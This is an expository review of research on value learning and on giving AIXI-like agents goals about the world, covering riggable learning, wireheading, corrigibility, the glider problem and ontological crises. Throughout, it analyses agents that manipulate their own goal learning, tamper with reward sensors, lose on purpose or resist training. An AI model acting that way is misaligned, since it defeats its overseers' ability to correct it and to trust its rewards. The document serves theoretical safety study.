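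The result depends on how the candidate utility functions are scaled. If the home function gave 4 instead of 1, it would express the same preference for home over office, but flying home would score 0.25×4 = 1 and the drone would ignore the calendar. Dewey's paper doesn't give a way to put the candidates on a common scale.

### Steering the evidence

An agent that acts on what it learns about its goals might try to learn that it has an easy goal. Dewey replied in a footnote that the agent can't purposefully raise or lower the probability of any utility function through its actions, as long as P obeys the axioms of probability.

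The drone satisfies this claim. Looking at the calendar leads to a probability for home of 0.25 in some cases and about 0.92 in the others, and the average is still 0.6. In general, the claim amounts to this equation:

```
Σ(H) P₁(H | h, a) × P₂(U | H) = P₂(U | h)     for every action a
```

The equation holds if P₁ and P₂ come from a single probability distribution over histories and utility functions, and if choosing an action is not itself evidence about which utility function is right. But Dewey's rule uses two separate functions, so P₂ can give valid probabilities after each history that are inconsistent with P₁'s predictions. Suppose the drone is certain that you would answer "home" if it called, and that P₂ would then give "home" a probability of 1. If P₂ gives "home" only 0.6 before the call, the drone can raise that to 1 by calling, although a consistent reasoner would already have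 assigned 1.

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) analyzes an agent that gives equal probability to two goals, baking cakes and killing people. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers which goal is right before it acts.

Armstrong first described a mistake in which the agent judges its later actions by its present values. If it asks, it is equally likely to end up baking one cake or causing three deaths. Its present values count each cake and each death as half a unit, so asking is worth 0.5×0.5 + 0.5×1.5 = 1. Not asking is worth 1.5, because the agent can go straight to causing three deaths, so it doesn't ask. If it judged each outcome by the values it would hold by then, asking would be worth 0.5×1 + 0.5×3 = 2, and it would ask. Armstrong thought Dewey's paper mixed the two approaches, because the paper didn't separate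 worlds that the agent can't tell apart.

Correcting this mistake isn't enough. Suppose the agent has worked out that the answer will be "cake", but its probabilities stay at one half until it asks. Asking would then lead to one cake, worth 1, while not asking is still worth 1.5, so the agent prefers to stay ignorant and kill three people. To rule this out, Armstrong required that no action change the expected probability of any utility function. He called this condition conservation of expected ethics, and Dewey thought the axioms of probability guaranteed it.

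Armstrong then found a case that meets this condition and still goes wrong. The agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. Left alone, it expects to make three of the easier thing, worth 1.5. If it asks, it will learn that the right goal is the harder one and make one of that, worth 1. It therefore avoids asking. Asking leaves the probability of each goal at one half on average, but it changes the probability of "cake" given that cakes are easy. Armstrong therefore strengthened the condition to cover the probability of each goal given any fact. An agent that meets the stronger condition never avoids free information about its values. He acknowledged that it wasn't clear how to design one, or whether the condition was too strong to be useful. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) has since proved a theorem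 on the value of refining one's own values, using an extension of a standard framework for rational choice.

Armstrong also offered a cruder method that does without probabilities over goals. When the agent switches from utility function u to utility function v, it receives a correction that cancels any gain or loss from the switch:

```
new utility = v − (expected v if the switch happens) + (expected u if it doesn't)
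```

If the agent expects 5 under u and 20 under v, its expected total after the switch is 20 − 20 + 5 = 5, so it gains nothing by blocking or hastening the change. But before the switch it cares only about u, so it would sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain now.

### Riggable learning

In 2020, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues turned these examples into a general theory in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They described a child who will become either a banker or a doctor and lets a parent's answer decide which. Being a banker is worth 10 by the banker's standard, and being a doctor is worth 1 by the doctor's. The kind of learning involved depends on what the child believes about the parents.

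| What the child believes | Kind of learning | Effect of choosing whom to ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable | None |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | Decides the career if the parents disagree, but the child can't predict which way |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | Decides the career |

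Learning is uninfluenceable if the right goal depends only on facts about the environment and the agent updates its beliefs about those facts by Bayes's rule. In that case, Dewey's footnote is correct. The footnote is false if learning is riggable, that is, if the agent's actions can shift the goal it expects to end up with.

In the middle category, the footnote can be true and still offer no protection. Armstrong and colleagues gave the example of an agent about to play chess. A coin flip will decide whether it plays white or black, and it is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the flip, it can take an action that reverses which side it will want to win, without changing the side it plays. Each goal has a probability of one half whether or not it takes this action. But losing is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses its goal and then loses on purpose.

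Riggable learning can even lead the child to accept a sure loss by both standards in order to be judged by the easier one. If asking the mother loses the child 1 point by either standard, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point the child would get by asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues proved that every riggable process either leads to this behavior or would do so if its reward functions were relabeled, and that unriggable processes never lead to it.

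Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on a small grid containing a pile of money, a stethoscope and two parents. Each step lowers the agent's reward by 0.1. The standard agent accepts the answer of whichever parent it asks first. The comparison agent treats the right career as the one the mother would name if the agent went straight to her. They used this answer as the true standard.

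| What the parents will say | Standard agent's behavior | Its own estimate | True reward | Comparison agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each, independently | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

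In the first case, the standard agent makes a pointless trip to hear an answer it could already predict, and in the second, it avoids a question because it can predict the answer.

The comparison agent illustrates a general remedy. An agent told to maximize whatever goal people will write in an envelope in an hour can write the goal itself. If it is instead told to maximize the goal they would have written had they never switched it on, forging the message does not help, because a forgery provides no evidence about what they would have written. This remedy limits flexibility, because designers who want to avoid rigging have to decide a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

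### Using rewards as evidence

Hutter's own contribution to value learning kept the reward signal but had the agent learn from it instead of maximizing it. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) modeled an agent that takes a single action, which leads to a state s of the world. A person with the true utility function gives a reward equal to the utility of s. The state may include tampered sensors, so the reward r that the agent observes can differ from the one the person gave. The agent knows how to predict r but doesn't know the true utility function, and it uses r as evidence about that function.

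The agent has two sets of beliefs. B predicts what will happen, including the readings of tampered sensors. C gives a probability to each candidate utility function u and updates it on the observed reward as if nobody had tampered with anything. The value of an action is:

```
V(a) = Σ(s, r, u) B(s | a) × B(r | s) × C(u | s, r) × u(s)
```

Everitt and Hutter proved that an agent that simply maximizes V is identical to a reward maximizer, so it doesn't avoid wireheading. When it observes a reward of 1 in state s, it rules out every candidate utility function that doesn't give s a utility of exactly 1. Its expected utility therefore equals its expected reward.

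In their chess example, the agent can reach a neutral position or a lost one, and can set its reward sensor to any reading.

| Candidate | Probability | Neutral position | Lost position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| u₁ (true) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| u₂ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The agent's best plan is to lose the game, which is easy, and fix its sensor at 1. It then takes the reading it rigged as proof that u₂ is right and that losing is worth 1, which is more than the 0 it can get from the neutral position.

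To solve this, Everitt and Hutter let the agent take an action only if, in every state that might result, B and C give the same probability to each possible reward. In the example, the probability that the fixed sensor will read 1 in the lost position is 1 under B but only 1/3 under C, so the rule forbids the plan. Nobody has to list the actions that count as tampering, because the agent can detect the mismatch by comparing its own beliefs.

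They proved that for the permitted actions, the value simplifies to:

```
V(a) = Σ(s, u) B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s)
```

The reward no longer enters the calculation, so the agent gains nothing by changing the reading. Losing the game is now worth 2/3×(−1) + 1/3×1 = −1/3, and the agent prefers the neutral position. It still learns from the reward it receives after acting. The constraint is a version of Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics, since it prevents the agent from expecting its beliefs about the goal to shift in a particular direction.

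In a toy experiment with 20 states and 10 candidate utility functions, a reward maximizer always chose a state in which its sensor was stuck at the highest reading. Under most settings, the constrained agent's permitted actions led only to states with working sensors.

The theorem assumes that B and C already agree wherever the sensors are intact, and Everitt and Hutter left open how to guarantee this in general. It also covers only one action and one reward rather than a lifetime of them. The constraint permits harmless tampering, such as fixing the sensor at 0 in the neutral position, where it would read 0 anyway. More seriously, the pool of candidates can include a utility function that values a high reading. This function fits every reading the agent could get, so no evidence can rule it out. If the agent starts out giving this function much weight, it may tamper with its sensor because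 it thinks people want high readings. Everitt and Hutter suggested limiting the pool to functions that ignore, or nearly ignore, the state of the sensors.

### From a formula to training data

Dewey had said that choosing the candidates and their probabilities was crucial and far from trivial. Soares concentrated on this choice in *The Value Learning Problem* (2015), the last of six reports setting out MIRI's research agenda, according to the institute's *New report* announcement (2015). He assumed that a sufficiently intelligent reward maximizer would seize its reward channel, and asked how a system could learn what to value from labeled examples, much as an image classifier learns to recognize cats.

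One danger is that the system might remove its own ability to learn. Suppose it gives high ratings to a world full of animatronic figures that imitate happy people, and predicts that more training would lower those ratings and lead it to build fewer figures. If it judges actions by its current ratings, it has a reason to stop the training. This is the first mistake in Armstrong's cake example, made by a machine that can also edit its own code. Soares used "corrigibility" to mean not resisting correction in this way, and reported that nobody had a complete proposal for it.

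The labels must also keep their meaning when the system's model of the world changes, for instance from atoms to protons, neutrons and electrons. Soares called this problem ontology identification.

Even with stable labels, the system can learn the wrong rule. Soares retold a well-known parable about a program trained to tell photographs of woods with hidden tanks from photographs of empty woods. It did well until it was tested on new ones. The two sets of photographs came from different days, one sunny and one cloudy, and the program had learned to detect brightness. Someone training a system on examples of happy and suffering people might likewise leave out a mechanical figure that imitates happiness, because its lack of value seems too obvious to mention.

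A careful system would notice when its examples leave a question open and ask its programmers, but it would also need to know which questions are worth asking. Soares imagined a system that asks about wind patterns in its first week and elevation in its second, and asks whether the happy figures need brains only after the programmers have lost interest.

A system with a good model of people could probably infer on its own that they care more about brains than about breezes. Soares therefore considered labeling part of the system's world model as its operator and writing explicit rules for extracting the operator's preferences from that part. Those rules would belong to P₂ in Dewey's formula.

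## Giving AIXI a goal about the world

Dewey's drone and Soares's labeled examples both need a way to refer to things in the world, such as a sandwich or an operator. AIXI's formula provides no way to do this. Its programs only have to predict percepts, so the designers can't tell which part of a program, if any, stands for a sandwich. In 2012, Yudkowsky made this a separate objection to AIXI. He wrote that people can easily make AIXI optimize any function of its sense data, such as reward, but can't make it optimize a feature of the outside world.

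Holden Karnofsky had used AIXI's precise definition to discuss a "tool AI" that would show people its plans instead of carrying them out. Yudkowsky replied that one program might predict the percepts by modeling atoms, another by modeling quantum fields, and a third by modeling giant moving paperclips. AIXI's final prediction can be a sum over all of these programs, which have only the percepts they print in common.

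### The glider problem

Yudkowsky proposed a test problem set in a very simple universe, such as John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either live or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbors, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears every four steps, shifted one square diagonally.

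The problem is to specify an agent that makes gliders. The designer may assume unlimited computing power but may not decide in advance how the agent will represent its universe. The agent has to consider as wide a range of models as AIXI does and still pursue actual gliders, whatever its sensors report. Yudkowsky said nobody knew how to do this.

Percepts alone aren't enough to define a goal about the world. Suppose the agent sees only a small window of the grid. One plan sends 1,000 gliders away outside the window, and another does nothing. The window stays empty either way, so any function of the percepts gives both plans the same score.

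Yudkowsky later added that he didn't expect anyone to find a glider-maximizing function of sense histories, unless the histories served only to update a model of the world and the utility function applied to that model. Tim Tyler objected that an agent has only its inputs and internal state to go on, so it has to calculate any utility from those. The two positions are compatible, because an agent can estimate the number of unseen gliders from its history, but only with a model in which it can tell what counts as a glider.

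Karnofsky thought ordinary software had already solved similar problems. Google Maps works from limited inputs and doesn't think as people do, but it makes good predictions about the world and displays them in a form people understand. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because programmers decided beforehand that the software would represent roads and junctions, a step the glider problem does not allow.

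Another reader thought the problem would be more interesting with limited computing power. An agent that can't simulate everything in full detail needs models at several levels, and Newtonian mechanics might be one of them whatever the deepest level turns out to be. Yudkowsky answered that limited computing power only reduces the number of representations an agent uses, which might still be large and impossible to fix in advance. The reader's suggestion could help if agents reliably arrived at the same intermediate levels, but neither argued that they would or wouldn't.

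The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* later reused the example, placing an agent with sensors in the Game of Life to study how to locate a structure inside a model. The post suggests that the same ideas would apply to finding a strawberry in a model of quantum field theory.

### Scoring whole histories

Anja Heinisch, a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, took up AIXI's goals in *Universal agents and utility functions* in late 2012. Heinisch compared AIXI's rewards to bars on a screen. AIXI tries to make the bars as high as possible, but nothing ties them to any pattern in the world. Heinisch therefore replaced the sum of rewards with a utility function u that scores the complete history of actions and percepts. This is close to Dewey's observation-utility maximizer, except that Heinisch kept AIXI's assumption that the agent will always choose the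 best action later.

Any reward maximizer fits this form, since u can add up the rewards in the history. Heinisch conceded that writing a better u is strictly harder than supplying rewards. *Save the princess* (Heinisch, 2013) gives an example in which the designers assign high numbers to histories they associate with rescuing a damsel in distress, but the agent finds it much easier to produce such a history by playing Super Mario.

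Between these posts, Heinisch proposed a general definition of wireheading. An agent is wireheaded if it systematically exploits a gap between its true utility, calculated from reality, and a substitute utility, calculated from its model of reality. Yudkowsky objected that an AI which does this is working exactly as its designers defined it. He argued that only the designers' intentions make it a wirehead, whereas in a human addict one part of the person wins out over another. As his objection shows, the definition doesn't say where an AI's "true utility" comes from if it isn't in the AI's own formula.

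Heinisch also considered what an agent should do if something will rewrite its utility function partway through. One reader gave an example in which an agent makes two outputs, each either A or B. At first it values AA at 10, AB at −1, BA at 0 and BB at 1. Before the second output, a program swaps the values of AA and AB.

An agent that plans as if its values will stay the same outputs A, expecting a utility of 10. Once its values change, it prefers B, so it ends up with AB, which is worth −1 by its original values. If it had foreseen the change, it would have started with B and ended with BB, worth 1. Heinisch didn't expect such an agent to foresee this, and favored one that adds up whatever utility it will experience in each cycle. A reader pointed out that Heinisch's agent would steer toward utility functions that are easy to satisfy. Another reader suggested an agent that predicts its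 later choices but judges them by its present values. This resembles the "realistic" agent that Everitt and colleagues analyzed in 2016.

### Scoring the hidden program

Alex Mennen objected that Heinisch's utility function still depends only on the agent's observations and actions, so the agent would exploit any gap in the function's penalties for tampering. Mennen's post *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012) therefore defines utility in terms of the environment program q and the agent's actions, which together determine everything that happens in the simulated world.

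The three agents use the same alternating maxima and sums. They differ only in the expression at the end of the formula, where Σ(q) adds up the programs that print the percepts in a given history:

```
AIXI:      (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ(q) 2^(−length(q))
Heinisch:  u(history)    × Σ(q) 2^(−length(q))
Mennen:    Σ(q) u(q, a₁…aₘ) × 2^(−length(q))
```

The first two lines give the same score to every program that prints the same percepts, while the third scores each program separately. Mennen concluded that this agent would be in no danger of wireheading. Computing its utility function requires running the program, working out everything that happens in it, and rating how desirable that is.

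Applying Mennen's formula to gliders, however, requires a way to find them in every possible program, which the formula doesn't supply. Finding gliders is easy if a program stores the grid as a table of cells. Another program might compress the grid, scramble it, or calculate the contents of the window by some method that never represents a grid. One commenter said the proposal assumed a utility function that already covered every computable way of describing the world.

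The same commenter found a second difficulty. If the world is at least as complex as the agent, the agent's hypotheses don't include the true world, so the utility function scores only approximations to it. The agent keeps those approximations because they predict percepts well, but they may still contain the wrong number of gliders.

Even when a correct program is available, it may not have enough weight. Suppose one program simulates the whole grid, and another, 10 bits shorter, simulates only the window. The agent can send 1,000 gliders outside the window or keep one glider in view.

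| Program | Relative weight | Gliders if it sends 1,000 away | Gliders if it keeps one in view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Window only | 1,024 | 0 | 1 |
| Whole grid | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |

Sending the gliders away scores 1,000, and keeping one in view scores 1,024 + 1 = 1,025, so the agent keeps one in view. If the departed gliders never affect the window again, no observation can correct the weights. In the Game of Life, the whole-grid program might well be the shorter one, because it needs no instruction to stop at the window's edge. But then the agent makes the right choice because that program is shorter, not because of any evidence it has observed.

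Heinisch proved in 2013 that the two approaches can express the same choices. To turn Mennen's utility function into one that scores histories, take the average over all programs that fit the history:

```
u(history) = Σ(q) 2^(−length(q)) × u(q, a₁…aₘ)  /  Σ(q) 2^(−length(q))
```

In the example, the history in which the agent sends 1,000 gliders away gets a score of 1,000/1,025, or about 0.98. This score is a function of AIXI's actions and percepts that represents a goal about the world, so the original objection is too strong if it means that no such function exists. But nobody can write the function down without first specifying how many gliders each program contains.

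The average is also harder to compute. A program may be able to approach Mennen's utilities from below, with estimates that only rise. The average requires dividing by the total weight, which is uncomputable, so its estimates can go up and down. For this reason Heinisch tentatively preferred Mennen's version.

But Heinisch had restated it using probability distributions over percepts instead of individual programs. Mennen was not satisfied. A program determines its entire internal state at every step, so an agent could care about symbols on a distant part of a tape that it will never see. A distribution over percepts may not specify any such state. The two programs in the table predict the same percepts, so under this restatement they could count as one environment with one score.

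*Save the princess* also includes a proof that an agent with a "well-specified" utility function won't build a delusion box. The proof assumes that the designers have identified every environment in which a certain action builds the box and have scored those environments accordingly. The result depends almost entirely on that assumption, and identifying those environments is the hard part.

### Learning a model and then scoring it

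Bill Hibbard had already proposed a more practical approach in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), which appeared in a journal the following year. His agent first infers a model of its environment and then calculates utility from the model. If h is the history and z is a possible sequence of hidden states, the idea is roughly:

```
Step 1:  model = best model of the environment, given h
Step 2:  utility(h) = Σ(z) P(z | h, model) × u(z)
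```

Mennen's agent scores every program that fits its observations, whereas Hibbard's relies on one model it has learned. Like Dewey's utility function, that model depends on the agent's actions as well as its observations, so it can account for the agent having covered its own camera.

Hibbard's paper presents examples of agents with model-based utility functions that don't choose to delude themselves. In a 2013 note, Hibbard gave a more familiar example, his own decision not to become a methamphetamine addict. His model of the world predicts that the drug would change his motives so that he no longer valued his health or his wife. He cares about both now, so he counts that change as a bad consequence.

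The note also gives an example of how such an agent can fail. If Hibbard's own model of the world classed a pistol as a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. He argued that any agent with an inaccurate model will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. That is a fair defense against the charge that model-based utility is unusually fragile, but accurate prediction isn't enough to solve the glider problem, because a model can predict every percept correctly and still have no part that the designers would recognize as a glider.

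Hibbard got around this by writing the utility function as a specification that the agent matches against its learned model. For example, the specification might describe a five-cell pattern that moves diagonally every four steps. If nothing in the model matches, the agent either fails or keeps searching its environment for a match. The specification therefore depends on assumptions about what the world contains and how the agent will represent it. These assumptions may be reasonable for a robot built to work among familiar objects, but they relax the condition that makes Yudkowsky's problem hard.

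### Carrying a goal into a new model

A goal specified in terms of an agent's current model of the world may no longer apply when that model changes. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that learns classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not mention atoms, so it no longer knows how to apply its goal. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states in an agent's model.

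AIXI never has such a crisis, because its reward channel stays the same whatever it believes about physics. But de Blanc wanted the goal to be about the world itself. He suggested that programmers write a utility function for one model they understand, and that a general procedure translate it into all the others.

His procedure works for models with a finite number of hidden states. Each action x has a matrix Tˣ of probabilities for moving between states, and another matrix, A, gives the probability of each observation in each state. Label the old model 0 and the new one 1. The procedure looks for a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and a second map, written φ⁻¹, that goes the other way. It chooses both so that each model can simulate the other as closely as possible:

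```
T₁ˣ ≈ φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ        A₁ ≈ A₀ φ
T₀ˣ ≈ φ T₁ˣ φ⁻¹        A₀ ≈ A₁ φ⁻¹
```

The first equation compares two ways of predicting what an action will do in the new model. One uses the new model directly. The other translates the present state into the old model, applies the action there, and translates the result back. De Blanc minimized the total of the mismatches, using Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it maps to.

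De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It wants to stand at the right end and believes the corridor has four positions, but then discovers that there are five. The table below shows the results from the best map his program found. The last column shows the results for a different goal, standing in the second of the four old positions.

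| New position | Old position it maps to | Utility for "right end" | Utility for "old position 2" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The translated goal is still to stand at the right end, as hoped. That case is easier than the glider problem because the agent can see when it is at the right end, so a goal about percepts would also have worked. The last column is a better test because the agent can't tell the middle positions apart by looking. The map still gives a sensible answer there because it takes into account how the agent moves between them.

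De Blanc's method comes closer than the other proposals to what Yudkowsky asked for. A designer could define gliders in an ordinary model of the grid and translate that definition into whatever model the agent learned. But de Blanc described the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models. His search also found several local optima, and the map in the table was the best of ten runs. He left open what to do with continuous models, steps of different lengths, or new sensors and motors. The method also always looks for the closest match to the old model's behavior, and that match need not preserve what people valued in the old model.

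### Goals without an upper limit

Even if someone solved all this and could count the gliders in any program, the count would have no upper limit on an infinite grid. De Blanc had already proved in 2009 that this creates a problem. His was one of the few objections to AIXI-like agents from this period that began as a theorem.

*Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) considers an agent with a utility function over infinite sequences of percepts. The theorem needs two conditions:

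1. The agent gives every computable environment some probability, and a program can calculate a lower limit on that probability from the environment's description.
2. Utility has no upper limit, and a program can confirm this by finding finite sequences of percepts, consistent with the past, that guarantee more than any chosen amount.

Under these conditions, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility also has no lower limit in the same sense, expected utility is always undefined. The agent then has no basis for choosing one action over another.

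The proof works because short programs can describe enormous numbers. For any number N, there is an environment that reproduces the percepts so far and then delivers percepts worth at least N, whatever the agent does. If a 100-bit program does this for N = 2^1,000, it has a weight of 2^−100 and contributes 2^900 to the expected utility.

To show that there are infinitely many such cases, de Blanc used a function B(n), the largest number that any of the first n programs prints. B(n) exceeds any computable function infinitely often. Under the condition on probabilities, a computable function limits how fast they can shrink, so infinitely many environments have utilities larger than 1 divided by their probability. Each adds at least 1 to the sum, so the sum can't converge. Experience never lowers the probability of these environments, because they all agree with the data so far.

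AIXI's expected reward is always finite, because AIXI has a last cycle and a finite set of possible rewards. The expected utility of Heinisch's agent is also finite if its percepts come from a finite set, because it then has only finitely many histories to consider, and one of them has the highest utility. Mennen's agent has no such guarantee, because infinitely many programs fit even a short history, and some of them contain enormous numbers of unseen gliders. Mennen acknowledged that the sum might not converge and assumed that utility was bounded. Heinisch's proof that the two versions are equivalent needs a similar assumption, because otherwise the average might not exist.

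De Blanc said his use of percepts was perhaps the paper's most questionable assumption. He compared it to saying that people care about their perceptions of their friends and families rather than the friends and families themselves. Changing that assumption wouldn't solve the convergence problem for an agent like Mennen's, as the unseen gliders show.

A designer can cap the utility of gliders, for instance by setting it to 1 − 1/(n+1) for n gliders. More gliders are still always better, but the agent becomes cautious. One certain glider is worth 0.5, while an even chance of 1,000 gliders or none is worth just under 0.5, so the agent prefers the single glider. Heinisch considered number systems that include infinite quantities as an alternative, but Mennen expected them to be of fairly limited use.

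### A wider class of utility functions

An agent that can live forever may fail to maximize its utility even if that utility is bounded. In Mennen's example, the agent has two actions, a and b. If it first chooses b in cycle n, its utility is 1 − 1/n, and if it always chooses a, its utility is 0. Waiting one more cycle is always better, so an agent that looks for the best next action chooses a forever and ends up with a utility of 0. To rule this out, Mennen required utility to be continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future can change it only slightly. Mennen proved that, under this condition, the agent achieves the highest expected utility available.

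In December 2025, Wyeth and Hutter, in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave AIXI a general utility function with a full mathematical foundation. They cited Mennen and Hibbard as predecessors and used an example almost identical to Mennen's to explain why they also required continuity. Their utility function scores histories of actions and percepts, including finite histories that end because a program has stopped producing percepts. For a policy, the value is:

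```
value = Σ(finite h) P(history ends at h) × u(h)
        + contribution of the histories that never end
```

They proved that a best policy exists for every continuous utility function of this kind. The first line of work treats semimeasure loss, the missing probability, as a chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter thought it equally natural to treat it as ignorance about what comes next. The agent can then assign the missing probability to the worst possible continuation, a cautious rule that they expressed with the Choquet integral.

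The two interpretations can lead to different choices. In one example, a safe action brings a reward of 1. A risky action brings 2, but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward in cycle t is weighted by 2^−t.

| Policy | Value if missing probability is death | Value if it is ignorance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always safe | 1 | 1 |
| Always risky | 2/3 | 4/3 |

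The agent prefers to play safe under the death interpretation. It prefers the risk under the ignorance interpretation because the smallest possible reward is 1, so even the worst continuation keeps yielding reward. If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the two interpretations agree, and both give AIXI's usual value. The ignorance interpretation also has a technical advantage. If a program can approach the utility function from below, then a program can also approach the best achievable value from below, which isn't true in general under the death interpretation.

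None of this solves the glider problem. Wyeth and Hutter's utility function takes actions and percepts as input, not the state of the grid. They wrote that their framework subsumes the earlier proposals, but Mennen scored programs so that two programs producing the same history could get different scores, and a function of histories can't do that. A designer could still use an estimate of the number of gliders as the utility, as long as it was continuous. An estimate that capped the count in each cycle and gave later cycles less weight might qualify. But to calculate it, the designer would need a rule for finding gliders in any program AIXI might consider, and Wyeth and Hutter don't provide one.

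## How the objections became named research problems

The glider problem started as a challenge in an online argument, and most of the other objections to AIXI started similarly. Between late 2011 and early 2015, the Singularity Institute, which became MIRI during this period, gathered some of these objections into lists, named them, and wrote a technical report about two of them.

### The first lists

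At the 2011 Singularity Summit, Yudkowsky gave a talk on open problems in Friendly AI. Viewers quoted several of them in a LessWrong thread, *official videos from the singularity summit*. One was to extend Solomonoff's method to higher-order logic and to anthropic reasoning, which concerns what observers can infer from their own existence. Another was to derive a utility function from a psychologically realistic model of how a person decides. One viewer thought some of the items were parts of a single problem, maximizing utility, and warned against treating it as three.

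Luke Muehlhauser, who had joined the institute as an intern that April and was soon running it, wrote a longer list, drawing on notes by Yudkowsky, Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In an early version, *open problems related to the singularity draft 1*, he guessed that an ideal prior would need "an anthropic, non-Cartesian, higher-order-logic version of Solomonoff induction". The draft's entry on priors mentioned AIXI's separation from its world only in the word "non-Cartesian". One reader asked what was wrong with Solomonoff's method. Another supposed that "Cartesian" referred to Yudkowsky's complaint that AIXI models a separate environment instead of a world with AIXI in it. This reader thought the complaint had nothing specifically to do with Solomonoff, and pointed to Orseau's papers on mortal agents.

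Muehlhauser published the finished list around the end of 2011 as *So You Want to Save the World*. The entry on priors still covered anthropic reasoning and second-order logic but no longer included the term "non-Cartesian". More of the objections about goals remained. Muehlhauser asked how to give an agent a utility function over the external world, and called Dewey's value learners only a first step. He also took up de Blanc's question of how an agent could keep its utility function when its ontology changed. He did not include a question about an agent whose hardware is part of its environment.

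The missing item, "Non-Cartesian version of Solomonoff induction", reappeared about six months later in *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"*. Muehlhauser wrote that new supporters kept asking for the institute's technical research agenda, and that it had so far explained little of it. He thought the institute should keep a good deal of the agenda secret, but he considered this problem among those safe to publish. He wanted to define these problems as precisely as possible, and he modeled the document on a list of open problems by Hutter. Yudkowsky would spend a month writing a series of posts, which a research team would then turn into an academic paper. Muehlhauser estimated that the project would require two months of Yudkowsky's time, 150 hours of his own and $40,000 for other contributors.

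### What a specialist should see

In June 2012, Yudkowsky used AIXI in his reply to Karnofsky to argue that Friendly AI needed full-time specialists, even if the aim was only Karnofsky's "tool AI". He described a specialist as someone who reads Hutter's equations as well as the English around them, and can see both reward seizure and the anvil problem in the equations.

The anvil remark had begun as a blog comment, and Yudkowsky still didn't derive it from the mathematics. But he promised that if anyone gave him a sufficiently precise design, he would show a neutral judge how its math would go wrong.

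The reply also contains an early form of the problem about goals. Yudkowsky argued that anyone who builds an AI with a predictive model of the world will also have to find the "user" inside that model, which is the glider problem with a person instead of a glider.

### From a meeting to Facebook to LessWrong

Yudkowsky still had not written up the problems when he and Muehlhauser met Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei in October 2013. In the transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky says his next task is to describe a set of open problems as quickly as possible, "maybe on Facebook for the first draft".

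Muehlhauser said that at the beginning of 2013 he had moved from favoring strategy research to favoring technical research. He thought nobody else would make the technical progress, and he found that technical work attracted stronger thinkers and more attention from academics. The visitors were not convinced that MIRI had picked the right problems. Steinhardt doubted that AI researchers generally considered reflection (a system's reasoning about itself) important. Amodei thought that an AI with an unreliable perceptual module could probably learn the module's limitations.

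Yudkowsky wrote down his thoughts on one problem on Facebook and answered questions there for several hours. Rob Bensinger worked out how to present the material as a series of LessWrong posts, and several people, including Yudkowsky, commented heavily on the drafts. According to a note under the first post, the aim was to use "as little Eliezer-time as possible". A reader later regretted that the original Facebook posts were gone, so part of this stage, like much of the earlier criticism, is hard to trace.

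### Naturalized induction and bridge hypotheses

Bensinger opened the series in December 2013 with *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, and the main posts ran until March 2014. He named the problem naturalized induction, and the name is still used. He wrote that the leading models of induction do not let reasoners treat their own computations as processes in the world.

His main addition was the bridge hypothesis, a belief about how the physical world is connected to the reasoner's experience. He explained it with an imaginary agent, Cai, that sees four colored squares at a time:

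```
CYYM   CYYY   CYCM   CYYY   ????      (C cyan, M magenta, Y yellow)
```

Cai believes it is the middle tile of a three-by-three grid whose tiles are black, white or gray. It thinks the four colors represent the tiles to its south, west, north and east, in that order. Two hypotheses fit everything it has seen.

| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical laws | Neighboring gray and white tiles swap shades, with extra rules for when tiles turn black or white | Neighboring gray and white tiles swap shades, and nothing else changes |
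| Bridge | Black looks cyan, white looks yellow, gray looks magenta | The same, except that a gray tile to the north looks cyan |

The hypotheses differ on the third group of colors, in which the northern square is cyan. Under A, the northern tile has turned black, while under B it is gray and Cai sees it wrongly. They also predict different future colors.

A has the simpler bridge and B has the simpler physics, so Cai's conclusion depends on how it weighs the two kinds of simplicity. Suppose it weights hypotheses by their total length, as Solomonoff's method does. If A needs 30 bits for its physics and 5 for its bridge, while B needs 20 and 12, B is 3 bits shorter and so eight times as probable. If only the physics counted, B would be about 1,000 times as probable.

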